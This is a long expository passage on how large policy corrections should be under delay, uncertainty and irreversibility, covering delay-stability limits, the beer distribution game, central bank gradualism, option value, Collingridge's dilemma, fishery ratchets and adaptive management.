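Suppose an official sees the gap two rounds late and always corrects by the full amount he sees. The gap has stood at 10 for some time. His first correction closes it, but he still sees a gap of 10 for two more rounds and corrects by 10 each time, so by round three he has overshot to −20. When he sees the overshoot he reverses, again for too long, and by round eight the gap is 40.

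The gap dies away only if *g* is positive and below

2·sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1))),

with the angle in radians. Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, credit this condition to a 1976 paper by Simon Levin and Robert May, who were studying population biology.

The limit comes from looking for patterns in which each round multiplies the gap by the same number λ. Substituting *x*(*t*) = λ^*t* into the equation gives λ^*d*·(1 − λ) = *g*, where a complex λ represents a swing back and forth. Swings die out if every solution λ has size below 1 and grow if any has size above 1. On the border, λ has size 1 and turns the pattern through some angle ω each round. Then *g* equals the size of 1 − λ, which is 2·sin(ω/2), and the smallest angle that satisfies the equation is ω = π/(2*d* + 1). *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the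 same limit in an equivalent form with a cosine and proves that solutions on the border move outwards as *g* increases.

A stable policy can still overshoot several times before it settles. To avoid any overshoot, the equation for λ must have a real solution between 0 and 1, which requires *g* to be at most *d*^*d*/(*d* + 1)^(*d* + 1), or at most 1 when there is no delay.

| Delay in rounds (*d*) | Swings die out if *g* is below | No overshoot if *g* is at most |
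|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Delay also reduces the margin for error in the model, because the limit applies to *g*·*k*. The official who made half corrections with a true *k* of 2.2 came within 1% of his target in two rounds. With a delay of one round, his *g*·*k* of 1.1 exceeds the limit of 1, and the same policy produces growing swings. *Mixed-gradients Distributed Filtered Reference Least Mean Square Algorithm* (2025) derives this combined limit for a network of noise-cancelling devices that exchange information with a delay. The maximum step is the same sine formula divided by a measure of how strongly the system responds.

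### Why more frequent reviews need smaller steps

The delay *d* is measured in rounds, although most real delays last a set amount of calendar time. If a policy's effects take a year to show, the delay is one round for an agency that reviews the policy yearly and twelve for one that reviews it monthly.

| Reviews per year | Delay in rounds | Limit on each correction | Limit on all corrections in a year |
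|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

The last column multiplies the limit on each correction by the number of reviews. This total never rises above π/2 (about 1.57), however often the agency meets. Monthly reviews let it act only about 50% more strongly over a year than annual reviews do. An agency that corrected half the gap every year would be safe, but if it switched to monthly reviews and still corrected half the gap each time, it would be far over the limit. Shortening the commitment period without shortening the feedback delay can make a policy less stable, unless the agency also takes smaller steps.

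The other remedy is to keep track of corrections that have not yet taken effect. The equation describes an official who responds to the gap he sees and forgets what he has already done about it. An official who remembers can make the full correction of 10 and then do nothing for the next two rounds, because he knows that 10 is already on its way. If his model is right, he closes the gap in one step without overshooting. But he needs to know how long the delay is and how strong the pending correction will be, and Lindblom hoped small steps would make that sort of theory unnecessary.

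### How people order when deliveries lag

John Sterman, a management scholar at MIT, tested whether people keep track of pending corrections. He used the Beer Distribution Game, a board game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders from stock and orders more from the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs $1.00. Every player puts in a dollar, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the money.

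In the game studied in Sterman (1987), *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 onwards. That is the only outside change, yet the players' orders and stocks swung widely. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, around week 20. Unfilled orders reached an average maximum of 35 cases, and then the late deliveries arrived and stocks climbed to 40. Teams spent about ten times as much as they would have by following a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

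Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players but analysed only the 11 whose records were nearly free of errors, which left 44 players. More erratic games tended to have more errors, so the published figures probably understate the problem slightly.

He then fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α·(desired level − stock − β·supply line).

The supply line is the beer that a player has ordered but not yet received. In the rule, α is the share of the shortfall that the player orders each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average. Costs were lowest when α = 1 and β = 1, so a player who counts the whole supply line can safely correct the whole shortfall at once. But the average β was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of the supply line.

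Two factory managers show how much this matters. The manager on a team called Grizzly ordered 65% of the shortfall every week and ignored the supply line. Production took three weeks, so the manager ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer three times before any of it arrived. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69. The simple delay equation would put the limit on the weekly correction for such a player at 62% or lower. The factory manager on a team called Suds faced even larger swings in incoming orders, but counted the whole supply line and corrected 35% of the shortfall a week. That factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

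After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew it rising steeply and then collapsing, and blamed customers for their losses. Someone who believes this will try to forecast demand better, but even a perfect forecast does not help a player who ignores the supply line. These players had revised their orders often and watched the results, but they did not learn what was going wrong, because they mistook the effects of their own orders for changes in customer demand.

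Some of the increase in orders was unavoidable. When demand rises unexpectedly, stock falls before new supplies arrive, and a firm can rebuild it only by producing more than it sells for a while. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) describes a computer simulation of a firm that accounts fully for work in progress. When orders rise 20%, the firm starts 42% more production at the peak, then settles smoothly at the new level. The repeated swings in the game appear only when people at least partly ignore the delay.

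Later work made it harder to blame missing information for the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how customer demand would vary, but the swings still grew from the retailer to the factory. In several other experiments that Sterman reviews, people gave the supply line too little weight even though it was clearly visible.

In his other well-known experiment, reported in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) asked 49 people, including economists, engineers and company presidents, to each manage investment for a simulated economy alone. They could see every figure on screen and take as long as they liked. New orders from the rest of the economy rose once, from 450 to 500 units. The best possible response restored balance five periods later, but only four people restored it within 36 periods.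 The average score, which measured the mismatch between supply and demand, was 31 times the optimum, or about 23 times without one extreme result. This task was harder in one respect, because building new factories required factory output, so each order temporarily made the shortage worse.

Language-model agents make a similar error in the beer game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of them amplified orders along the chain even when demand was transparent, though their orders varied much less than those of human players. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites evidence that these agents also fail to count the whole supply line, and that negotiation between agents can reduce the swings in orders.

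### When uncertainty calls for a larger step

Brainard's result depends on where the uncertainty lies. In his model, the unknown number multiplies the action, so a smaller action makes the outcome less uncertain. If the unknown number instead multiplies the part of the problem that remains, a central bank reduces uncertainty by correcting more of the problem.

The persistence of inflation is such a number. Suppose inflation is again 4 points too high, and a rise of *u* certainly lowers it by *u*, at a cost in lost jobs of *u*². A fraction ρ of the remaining excess lasts into the next year. The bank minimises

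*u*² + (average of ρ²)·(4 − *u*)².

If the bank knows that ρ is 1, the best rise is 2 points. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but the average of ρ² is 1.25, and this uncertainty increases the best rise to 2.22 points.

*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to Roger Craine's 1979 work and lists several economists who later confirmed it in more complex models. One of them, Söderström, found in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) that uncertainty about persistence can make a stronger response optimal, while uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens the response.

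A planner who prepares for the worst case instead of averaging over the possibilities may make a larger correction. In the same example, the planner would assume that ρ is 1.5 and raise rates by 2.77 points. Worst-case planning can also cancel Brainard's caution. If *k* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, Brainard's rule gives a rise of 3.2 points, which could miss the target by as much as 2.4. A rise of 4 can miss by at most 2, so the worst-case planner chooses 4, as would someone certain that *k* is 1. Worst-case planning can favour larger or smaller corrections, depending on which outcome the planner most wants to avoid.

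In a variation on his golf example, Bernanke put the hole on a raised plateau, where a weak putt will roll back out of bounds. A golfer with an unfamiliar putter should then hit the ball harder than usual, because a threshold like the plateau's edge makes falling short much worse than overshooting.

Some problems also grow while the policymaker waits. If a gap grows by a fraction *r* each round, the fraction corrected, *g*, must exceed *r* to shrink it. An official who corrects 10% of a problem that grows by 20% a round falls further behind every time. Delay also limits how large the correction can be. With a delay of one round, *g* must be above *r* but below 1. If the problem doubles every round, *r* is 1 and no value of *g* works, so the official has to get evidence sooner or keep track of his pending corrections.

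### Gradualism at central banks

Central banks face most of these conditions at once, since they are unsure how strongly interest rates affect the economy and must wait months or years to find out. They usually change rates in small steps. Bernanke counted 24 cuts by the Federal Reserve between June 1989 and September 1992, 21 of them a quarter of a point, which lowered its main rate by 6.75 percentage points in total. He contrasted this with a "cold turkey" approach of going straight to the rate the bank thinks it will eventually need.

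His case for gradualism began with uncertainty. Besides citing Brainard, he argued that economic data contain errors that only later revisions reveal. He also argued that a central bank moving in small steps depends less on quantities nobody can observe, such as the interest rate at which the economy would be in balance. Gradual changes, he thought, could also give banks and households more time to adjust.

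Bernanke also argued that small steps can have larger effects than their size suggests. Rates on mortgages and business loans depend on what lenders expect the central bank to do over many years. If a central bank is known for moving repeatedly in one direction, lenders treat a quarter-point rise as the first of several and raise long-term rates at once. When Bernanke spoke in May 2004, the Federal Reserve had kept its rate at 1% for some time, but long-term rates had already risen by a point or more in the previous few months. The Fed could still change course at its next meeting, yet much of its policy's effect came from the path lenders expected it to follow.

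The economist Glenn Rudebusch doubted that the Federal Reserve was being gradual on purpose. If the economy changes slowly, a central bank that responds fully and promptly to each piece of news will also change its rate slowly. Bernanke replied that, in recent studies, explaining the historical pattern had generally required both deliberate gradualism and a slowly changing economy. A long series of small rate changes is therefore weak evidence that the bank was being cautious.

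Bernanke did not always recommend small steps. Between January 2001 and June 2003, the Federal Reserve, worried that falling inflation would turn into falling prices, cut rates by 5.5 percentage points in 13 steps, nine of them half a point. He thought the risk of doing too little had outweighed the risk of doing too much.

Central banks faced that choice in the other direction twenty years later. When inflation rose in 2021, many central bankers expected it to fade as supply problems eased. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when consumer prices were about 8% higher than a year before. The European Central Bank (ECB) did not start raising rates until July. By late August inflation was approaching 10% in Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top central bankers deliver hawkish message at Jackson Hole*. To catch up, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.75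 points four times in a row that year.

Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, argued at that meeting for forceful action in Schnabel (2022), *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*. According to an opinion article in The Hill, she said central banks could act cautiously, on the view that interest rates are the wrong remedy for disrupted supply, or with determination, even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. She preferred determination, and her first reason was uncertainty about how long inflation would persist. Craine and Söderström had found that this kind of uncertainty can justify a larger response.

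The slow start in 2021 was due more to a wrong forecast of how long inflation would last than to a preference for quarter-point moves, so it is clearer evidence against waiting than against small steps. It is hard to say how much harm the delay did, because we can't observe what would have happened if rates had risen earlier. Inflation later fell a long way, partly because energy prices and supply problems eased.

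Both banks revised their strategies in 2025. The Federal Reserve dropped its 2020 policy of letting inflation run moderately above 2% after periods below it. The ECB had previously called for especially forceful or persistent action only when interest rates were close to their lower limit and inflation threatened to stay too low. It now called for appropriately forceful or persistent action against any large and sustained departure from its target, in either direction.

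## Reversible steps and the value of keeping options open

The rules for sizing a correction assume that an official who overcorrects can reverse the mistake. A central bank that raises interest rates too much can cut them at its next meeting, but a government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot restore the old valley. If a step is hard to undo, the decision-maker also has to ask whether to take it now or wait until she knows more.

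Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision has uncertain effects and can't be reversed. The economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in a separate paper that year. The standard example is a government deciding whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the extra value of an action that keeps choices open until more is known.

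### What waiting is worth

Suppose a project earns 2 in its first year and is equally likely to earn or lose 10 in its second. Between the two years, everyone learns which it will be. An owner who waits gives up the 2 but can start in the second year if the news is good.

| | Start now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The project is irreversible | 2 + ½·10 + ½·(−10) = 2 | ½·10 + ½·0 = 5 |
| The owner can abandon it for a cost of 1 | 2 + ½·10 + ½·(−1) = 6.5 | 5 |

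If the project is irreversible, the owner should wait, because she can then collect the 10 and avoid the loss. If she can abandon it cheaply, she should start at once, because she gets the first year's income and still avoids most of the loss. With an exit cost of *c*, starting is worth 7 − *c*/2, which is more than the 5 she expects from waiting as long as *c* is below 4.

An analyst who replaced the uncertain second year with its average would get the irreversible case wrong. The average of +10 and −10 is 0, so he would compare 2 for starting with 0 for waiting, and start. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake. If *B* is the second-year payoff, the value they left out is

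E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0) = 5 − 0 = 5,

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term lets the owner choose after the news, and the second makes her choose before it. The difference is never negative, because an owner who hears the news can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the calculation only averages sums of money.

Waiting has this value only if the owner will learn something and can still act on it. With no news between the two years, waiting would be worth 0. Fisher concluded that quasi-option value is the same as the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found in business investment. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* corrects him by showing that the business version also includes a gain from postponement unrelated to uncertainty. For example, a firm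 might wait because it knows the same machine will be cheaper next year.

The size of the possible gain does not affect whether the owner should wait, because she collects the same 10 whether she starts now or next year. If *p* is the chance of the loss, starting the irreversible project now beats waiting by 2 − 10*p*, so she should start now only if *p* is below 20%. This assumes that the gain will still be available next year. If a competitor might take it first, waiting is worth less.

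### Who will pay for an exit

A decision-maker who counts only the first year compares 2 with 0 and starts the project in both cases. He is right to start the reversible one, but he does so without considering the option to exit.

Suppose a builder offers him the irreversible project, which yields 2 in the first year, or a version with an exit, which yields 1.9. He takes the irreversible one, which gains him 0.1 in the first year but loses him 4.4 in expected value over the two years. A decision-maker who counts both years and expects the news would give up as much as 1.5 for the exit, because without it she would wait and expect 5, compared with 6.5 if the exit were free.

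The short-sighted owner would still use an exit if he had one. If the news is bad in the second year, he will pay 1 to avoid losing 10. But he won't pay for an exit in advance, so he will have one only by luck. Frequent revision therefore doesn't by itself make a policy reversible, because a decision-maker can review the policy every year and, at each review, choose the option that leaves fewer options for the next one.

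Decision-makers keep their options open only if they value outcomes over a long horizon or follow a rule that someone else imposes. A long horizon is not quite enough by itself. The analyst who used averages counted both years and still started the irreversible project, because he did not expect to learn anything.

An outside rule could be a charge. If a regulator charged 5 for starting the irreversible project and 0.5 for starting the one with an exit, the short-sighted owner would see payoffs of −3 and 1.5. These payoffs equal the value of starting minus the value of waiting, so he would make the right choice in both cases without thinking about the second year. The same reasoning applies to a software agent that is rewarded one step at a time and can delete files it cannot restore.

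However, the regulator needs the foresight that the owner lacks, because it must calculate the charges from the second-year payoffs. A cruder rule, such as a ban on irreversible projects until the news arrives, requires less knowledge, but it also delays projects that should start immediately, including those with only a 5% chance of the loss.

### When the prospect of learning favours the less flexible choice

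Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that anyone who expects to learn more should keep more options open in all-or-nothing choices like the project above, but not in every kind of choice.

In Epstein's model, a person makes one choice, receives some information, makes another choice, and then learns the outcome. Epstein compared people who begin with the same uncertainty but expect better or worse information between the two choices. Better information makes their later beliefs more varied, so they are more often confident one way or the other, though the average belief stays the same. Its effect on the first choice depends on how the benefit of choosing a little more varies with those later beliefs. Better information calls for more of the first choice if this benefit is a convex function of the beliefs (one that curves upwards), and less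 if it is concave. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

One of his examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. An extra hectare left unpaved is worth something later only if the planner turns out to want it as farmland, since otherwise he paves it then. That gives the upward curve, so a planner who expects to learn more should pave less now. But this holds only if the information could change what he does. If every possible report would leave him wanting more highways, better reports make no difference to how much he should pave today.

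Saving is different, although spending is also irreversible. Someone who expects to learn which investments are good has a reason to keep more money for later, when she can use what she learns. But the information also makes her better off in the future, which gives her a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, which reason is stronger depends on how quickly the value of extra spending falls as a person spends more, which he calls α.

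To see the size of the effect, suppose a person divides her wealth over three years. Savings earn nothing in the first year. In the second, they will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. The table gives the share of her wealth she should save in the first year.

| α | If she learns the return only at the end | If she learns it before her second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
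| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

When α is 2, the prospect of learning makes her save slightly less, which leaves her with fewer options. The differences here are small. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised. It finds the same kind of exception that Epstein found, among people who are reluctant to shift spending between periods.

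### When both acting and waiting are irreversible

In the project example, waiting was always the flexible choice. Pollution policy is harder because both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes both kinds. A power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust cannot recover the money if the pollution later proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and some damage to ecosystems is permanent, which is a reason to act.

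Suppose controls cost 4 and would fully prevent damage that is equally likely to be 10 or 0. A government that acts now pays 4. If it waits, it learns whether the damage is real and can then adopt the controls at the same price, but they may prevent less of the damage. Waiting costs 2 on average if the controls can still prevent all of it, and 5 if they can no longer prevent any. The government should wait only if it could still prevent at least 60% of the damage later.

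Now suppose the government could sell the equipment for 3 if the pollution proved harmless. Acting now would then cost only 2.5 on average, and the government should wait only if it could still prevent at least 90% of the damage later. Whether acting or waiting keeps more options open depends on how much of the spending and the damage can be undone.

Pindyck's basic model gives a large advantage to waiting. The estimated harm from a unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and the government chooses when to cut emissions to zero for good. Uncertainty multiplies the level of harm at which it should act by γ/(γ − 1). If the estimate has no upward or downward trend, then

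γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²),

where *r* is the discount rate and σ is the typical yearly change in the estimate. With *r* at 4% and σ at 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the level that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires. But this model makes the policy a single permanent commitment whose cost is entirely sunk. A government that could drop the policy later would have less reason to wait.

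The economist Charles Kolstad studied both irreversibilities together. According to Pindyck, faster learning in Kolstad's 1992 model calls for lower emissions now if pollution is permanent and the policy has no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can call for either lower or higher emissions now. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the choice as one between emitting too little today and investing too little in equipment that may go to waste.

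In several models of climate change, the sunk cost mattered more. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle the question. Their working paper then adapted an existing empirical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of learning called for smaller initial emission cuts. Fisher and Narain (2003) also found that the sunk cost of equipment had a stronger effect than the persistence of the gases.

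The prospect of learning changes the best policy in these models, but the best cut may still be large, so the results don't imply that governments should do nothing in the meantime. The models also assume that governments learn about the damage over time whatever they do, though sometimes people learn only by acting. If the owner in the project example could discover the second-year payoff only by starting, waiting would be worth 0 and the version with an exit would still be worth 6.5.

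Governments can also make the policy itself easier to reverse. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may encourage more flexibility.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In the models above, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. David Collingridge thought that people developing a new technology usually cannot do this. In a 1980 book on the social control of technology, he argued that a technology is easiest to change in its early stages, when nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

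His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Later the harms were obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He wanted decision-makers to prefer options that they could correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, gives his definition: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can remove that damage quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out several related tests:

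- **Control cost:** how much it costs to apply a remedy after a mistake. If nobody knows this in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail.
- **Response time:** how long it takes to find a mistake and put it right.
- **Sensitivity to error:** how much worse the result of a wrong decision is than the result of the right one.
- **Remaining options:** whether other technologies are still available, so that society does not depend on one.

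Collingridge also looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct, such as long construction times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap per unit once they work, but they are expensive to correct if the decision was wrong. Drawing on Lindblom, he argued that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. That advice would rule out some projects that are useful only at full size.

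A mistake can also be hard to notice because the decision changes the evidence. Collingridge described energy planners who build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, so demand grows, and the planners conclude their forecast was right.

Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to buy requires some prediction. In the project example, the exit is worth 1.5 if the chance of the loss is 50%, but only 0.09 if the chance is 1%. Someone who knows nothing about the chance cannot tell whether an exit priced at 1 is worth buying. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting options is useless without knowing which ones people will want. He recommends that developers include some correctable options among those they pursue, but he rejects the idea that every technology must be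 correctable.

This objection weakens Collingridge's rule but doesn't make his tests useless. An engineer can see from the plans that a dam takes ten years to build and has no other use, even if she has no idea what might go wrong with it, so she can rank designs by how hard they are to correct. But she needs a forecast to decide how much extra to pay for a design that is easier to correct.

### How small steps become hard to undo

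A series of small, reviewable decisions can leave a policymaker as committed as one large decision would. Lindblom's traffic engineer faced this problem when shops opened along his new one-way streets.

Sunk costs are one reason a step can be hard to reverse. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions fishing fleets as a common example of equipment that is hard to convert to another use. Suppose a boat must earn $100,000 a year to repay its price and another $60,000 to cover fuel, crew and repairs. Nobody would buy it expecting to earn less than $160,000. But once an owner has bought it and cannot sell it for other work, he will keep fishing as long as it brings in more than $60,000, even if earnings fall below the level that justified buying it.

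*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that groups that benefit from a technology can also obstruct later attempts to control it. Infrastructure makes control harder too, because roads, ports and factories that serve one technology lose much of their value without it. In the earlier example, if growing dependence raised the cost of leaving the project by half each year, starting from 1, the cost would pass 10 after six years. The owner could still leave at any review, but leaving would then cost her more than the loss she wanted to avoid.

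Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), describe how this happens in fisheries. During a stable period, the catch settles at a level that is often already too high. Then several good years encourage owners to buy more boats and build more processing plants. When fish numbers return to normal, the fleet is too big. The industry asks the government for help, and because many jobs are at stake, the government usually pays subsidies. These subsidies, which may look temporary, keep the extra boats fishing.

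The fleet grows easily in good years and is hard to shrink in bad ones, so Ludwig and colleagues compare the process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. Pitcher (2001) later named it "Ludwig's ratchet". Suppose a fleet grows by 20% in each good spell and shrinks by 5% in each bad one. After five cycles of good and bad spells, it is about 1.9 times its original size, even though no single decision caused all that growth and even if the average number of fish has not changed.

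Natural ups and downs in the stock also hide the damage, so managers may not detect overfishing until it is severe. Peru's anchoveta catch fell from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing within a few years. Even after extensive study, scientists disagreed about how much of the collapse was due to fishing and how much to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Some stocks may also fall too low to recover.

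In a short essay, Ludwig and colleagues claim that people "inevitably" overexploit resources, which is too strong for their own evidence. They note that Pacific salmon catches in Alaska reached record levels after managers let more fish spawn and reduced fishing on the high seas, helped by favourable ocean conditions. But the ratchet requires only an industry that can expand faster than it can contract and a government that gives in to pressure in bad times.

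An annual quota can be less reversible than it looks. Officials can lower it every year, but by then boat owners have loans to repay and reason to oppose a cut. Ludwig and colleagues advise managers to favour reversible actions and to treat people's motives as part of the system they manage. In a fishery, that means limiting new boats during good years, when the stock looks healthy and a manager who considers only this year's catch has no reason to refuse them.

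## Adaptive management as a method of learning from policy

A manager who limits new boats in good years, as Ludwig and colleagues advised, may still not know how many fish the stock can spare. Researchers may be unable to find out unless the fleet fishes at different rates and someone records what happens. Adaptive management therefore uses each quota to learn about the stock as well as to limit the catch.

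### Workshops in British Columbia

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed adaptive management in the 1970s. *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) traces it to Holling's 1973 paper on resilience, a system's ability to go through a disturbance, reorganise and keep its basic structure. Holling thought much ecological theory of the time was too static and too certain to guide the management of such systems.

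Carl Walters, who became his central partner, published an early paper on adaptive management with Ray Hilborn in 1978 and wrote the main book on the method's techniques in 1986. According to the blog Ecological Rants, whose author was at the university at the time, the three men worked mostly on fisheries, where management is "both possible and essential".

They held workshops in which scientists and officials who knew a region built a computer simulation of it together. When nobody knew how some part of the system worked, the group ran the simulation with rival versions of that part. They dropped the question if the results didn't change, and made it a research priority if they did. The group then tried three or four extreme policies with contrasting aims before looking for one that balanced economic, social and ecological goals.

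One of the first workshops dealt with holiday property on the Gulf Islands, off the coast of British Columbia. Holling knew little about land speculation, so the group adapted his equations for predators and prey. Plots of land were the prey, speculators were the predators, and land went to the highest bidder at a yearly auction. By Holling's account, the predictions held up for at least two decades. The group analysed more than 30 real problems, from tourism in the Austrian Alps to Canadian fisheries, while developing the approach, according to IIASA, a research institute in Austria that took part in the work.

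Holling started each workshop with two goals: a distant aim that people could approach but never fully reach, and a first step that would leave or create options for a second. Participants therefore planned only the first step in detail, but they judged it by the distant aim.

### The cycle

The method that came out of this work repeats six steps.

1. Managers agree on an objective they can measure and list the actions open to them.
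2. Scientists write down rival models of how the system responds to those actions, and give each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the best predictor.
3. Managers choose the action that best serves the objective, given the current weights.
4. Scientists record what each model predicts will follow.
5. Survey crews measure what actually happens.
6. Scientists raise the weights of the models that predicted well and lower the others, and managers choose again.

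The fourth step separates the method from trial and error. Suppose duck numbers rise by 5% after a long hunting season, but the spring was wet and every model had predicted a rise of 15%. Someone working by trial and error would conclude that long seasons are safe, when the season may have done more harm than anyone expected. Adaptive management extends Popper's idea of reform as a test by adding rival theories and a rule for comparing them.

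Adaptive management does not suit every problem. Johnson and Pine (2026), in *Governing for Learning*, limit it to decisions that recur, involve uncertainty that study can reduce, and concern something managers can control at least moderately. Fred Johnson spent years developing the US duck-hunting programme described below.

Adaptive management requires a decision that recurs, over time or in several places, so that managers can use what they learn. A government that will build only one dam can't apply the lessons to another. The uncertainty has to be reducible, which rules out problems where the only unknown is next year's weather. It also has to affect the choice, since managers gain nothing by resolving it if they would act the same way regardless. The mackerel fishery discussed earlier would probably be unsuitable because of a lack of control.

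Johnson and Pine add several practical conditions and recommend considering another approach if any of them is not met. The decision-maker needs legal authority over the problem, and the people affected need to be able to compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives. Scientists need to be able to build plausible models and monitor the results, and managers need to be able to change the decision later. Johnson and Pine also exclude cases of "deep" uncertainty, where people cannot say what the possibilities are, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

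### How one survey changes the weights

Scientists update the weights with Bayes' theorem. They multiply each model's old weight by the likelihood of the survey result under that model, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. If survey errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−(observed − predicted)² / 2σ²).

Take two equally trusted models, which predict 8.0 and 7.0 million ducks. The survey finds 7.2 million, and σ is 0.5 million.

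| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the survey | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prediction (millions) | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Error (millions) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.278 | 0.923 |
| Weight after the survey | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The managers keep model A and give its predictions 23% of the weight when they choose the next season. If the two models missed by the same amounts again, A's weight would fall to 8%.

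Managers learn faster when the predictions are further apart relative to the error. If B is right, a typical survey multiplies the odds in B's favour by exp(*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the gap between the two predictions. With a gap of 1 million, the factor is about 7. With a gap of 0.2 million, it is only 1.08, and managers would need 25 surveys to learn as much as they would from one survey with the larger gap. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* therefore recommends using models that make clearly different predictions about the effects of an action.

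The weights also depend on an accurate estimate of σ. If the true error is 1.0 million instead of 0.5 million, the same survey should move the weights only to 0.43 and 0.57. Scientists who leave out some sources of error will therefore become confident too quickly.

A high weight doesn't mean that a model is good. If the survey had found only 3.0 million ducks, the odds in favour of model B would have been about 66 million to one, even though its prediction would have been 4 million too high. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, warn that the weights measure only relative performance, and that the best model in a poor set should give managers little comfort.

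### Passive and active learning

In passive learning, managers choose the action that looks best under the current weights and learn from the outcome. In active learning, they also consider how much they would learn from each action, and they may accept a worse result now to make better decisions later. Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022), in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management*, credit Walters and Hilborn with the idea of policies that balance immediate results against learning. Such a policy might temporarily push a population to an unusual level to see how it responds.

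In this invented example, managers can allow an ordinary hunting season or a long one. They give equal weight to two models, one in which hunting does little harm to the duck population and one in which it does a lot. The table shows how many million ducks hunters would shoot in a year.

| | Hunting does little harm | Hunting does much harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary season | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
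| Long season | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The managers cannot learn which model is right from an ordinary season, because both models predict the same result. They would find out from one long season. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that a long season would do no lasting damage.

A manager who counts only the current year compares 1.0 with 0.9 and chooses the ordinary season. The following year she faces the same comparison with the same weights, so she makes the same choice, however often she reviews the policy.

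A manager who looks ten years ahead and plans to use what she learns would try the long season. She expects 0.9 million ducks in the first year. After that, she expects 1.15 million a year, the average of 1.3 million if long seasons prove safe and 1.0 million if she has to return to ordinary ones. Her ten-year total is 11.25 million, compared with 10 million from ordinary seasons. Even over two years, she expects more ducks from the experiment, 2.05 million compared with 2 million.

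The same reasoning holds for any experiment. The value of an action is

expected result now + expected value of later decisions, given what the manager will know by then.

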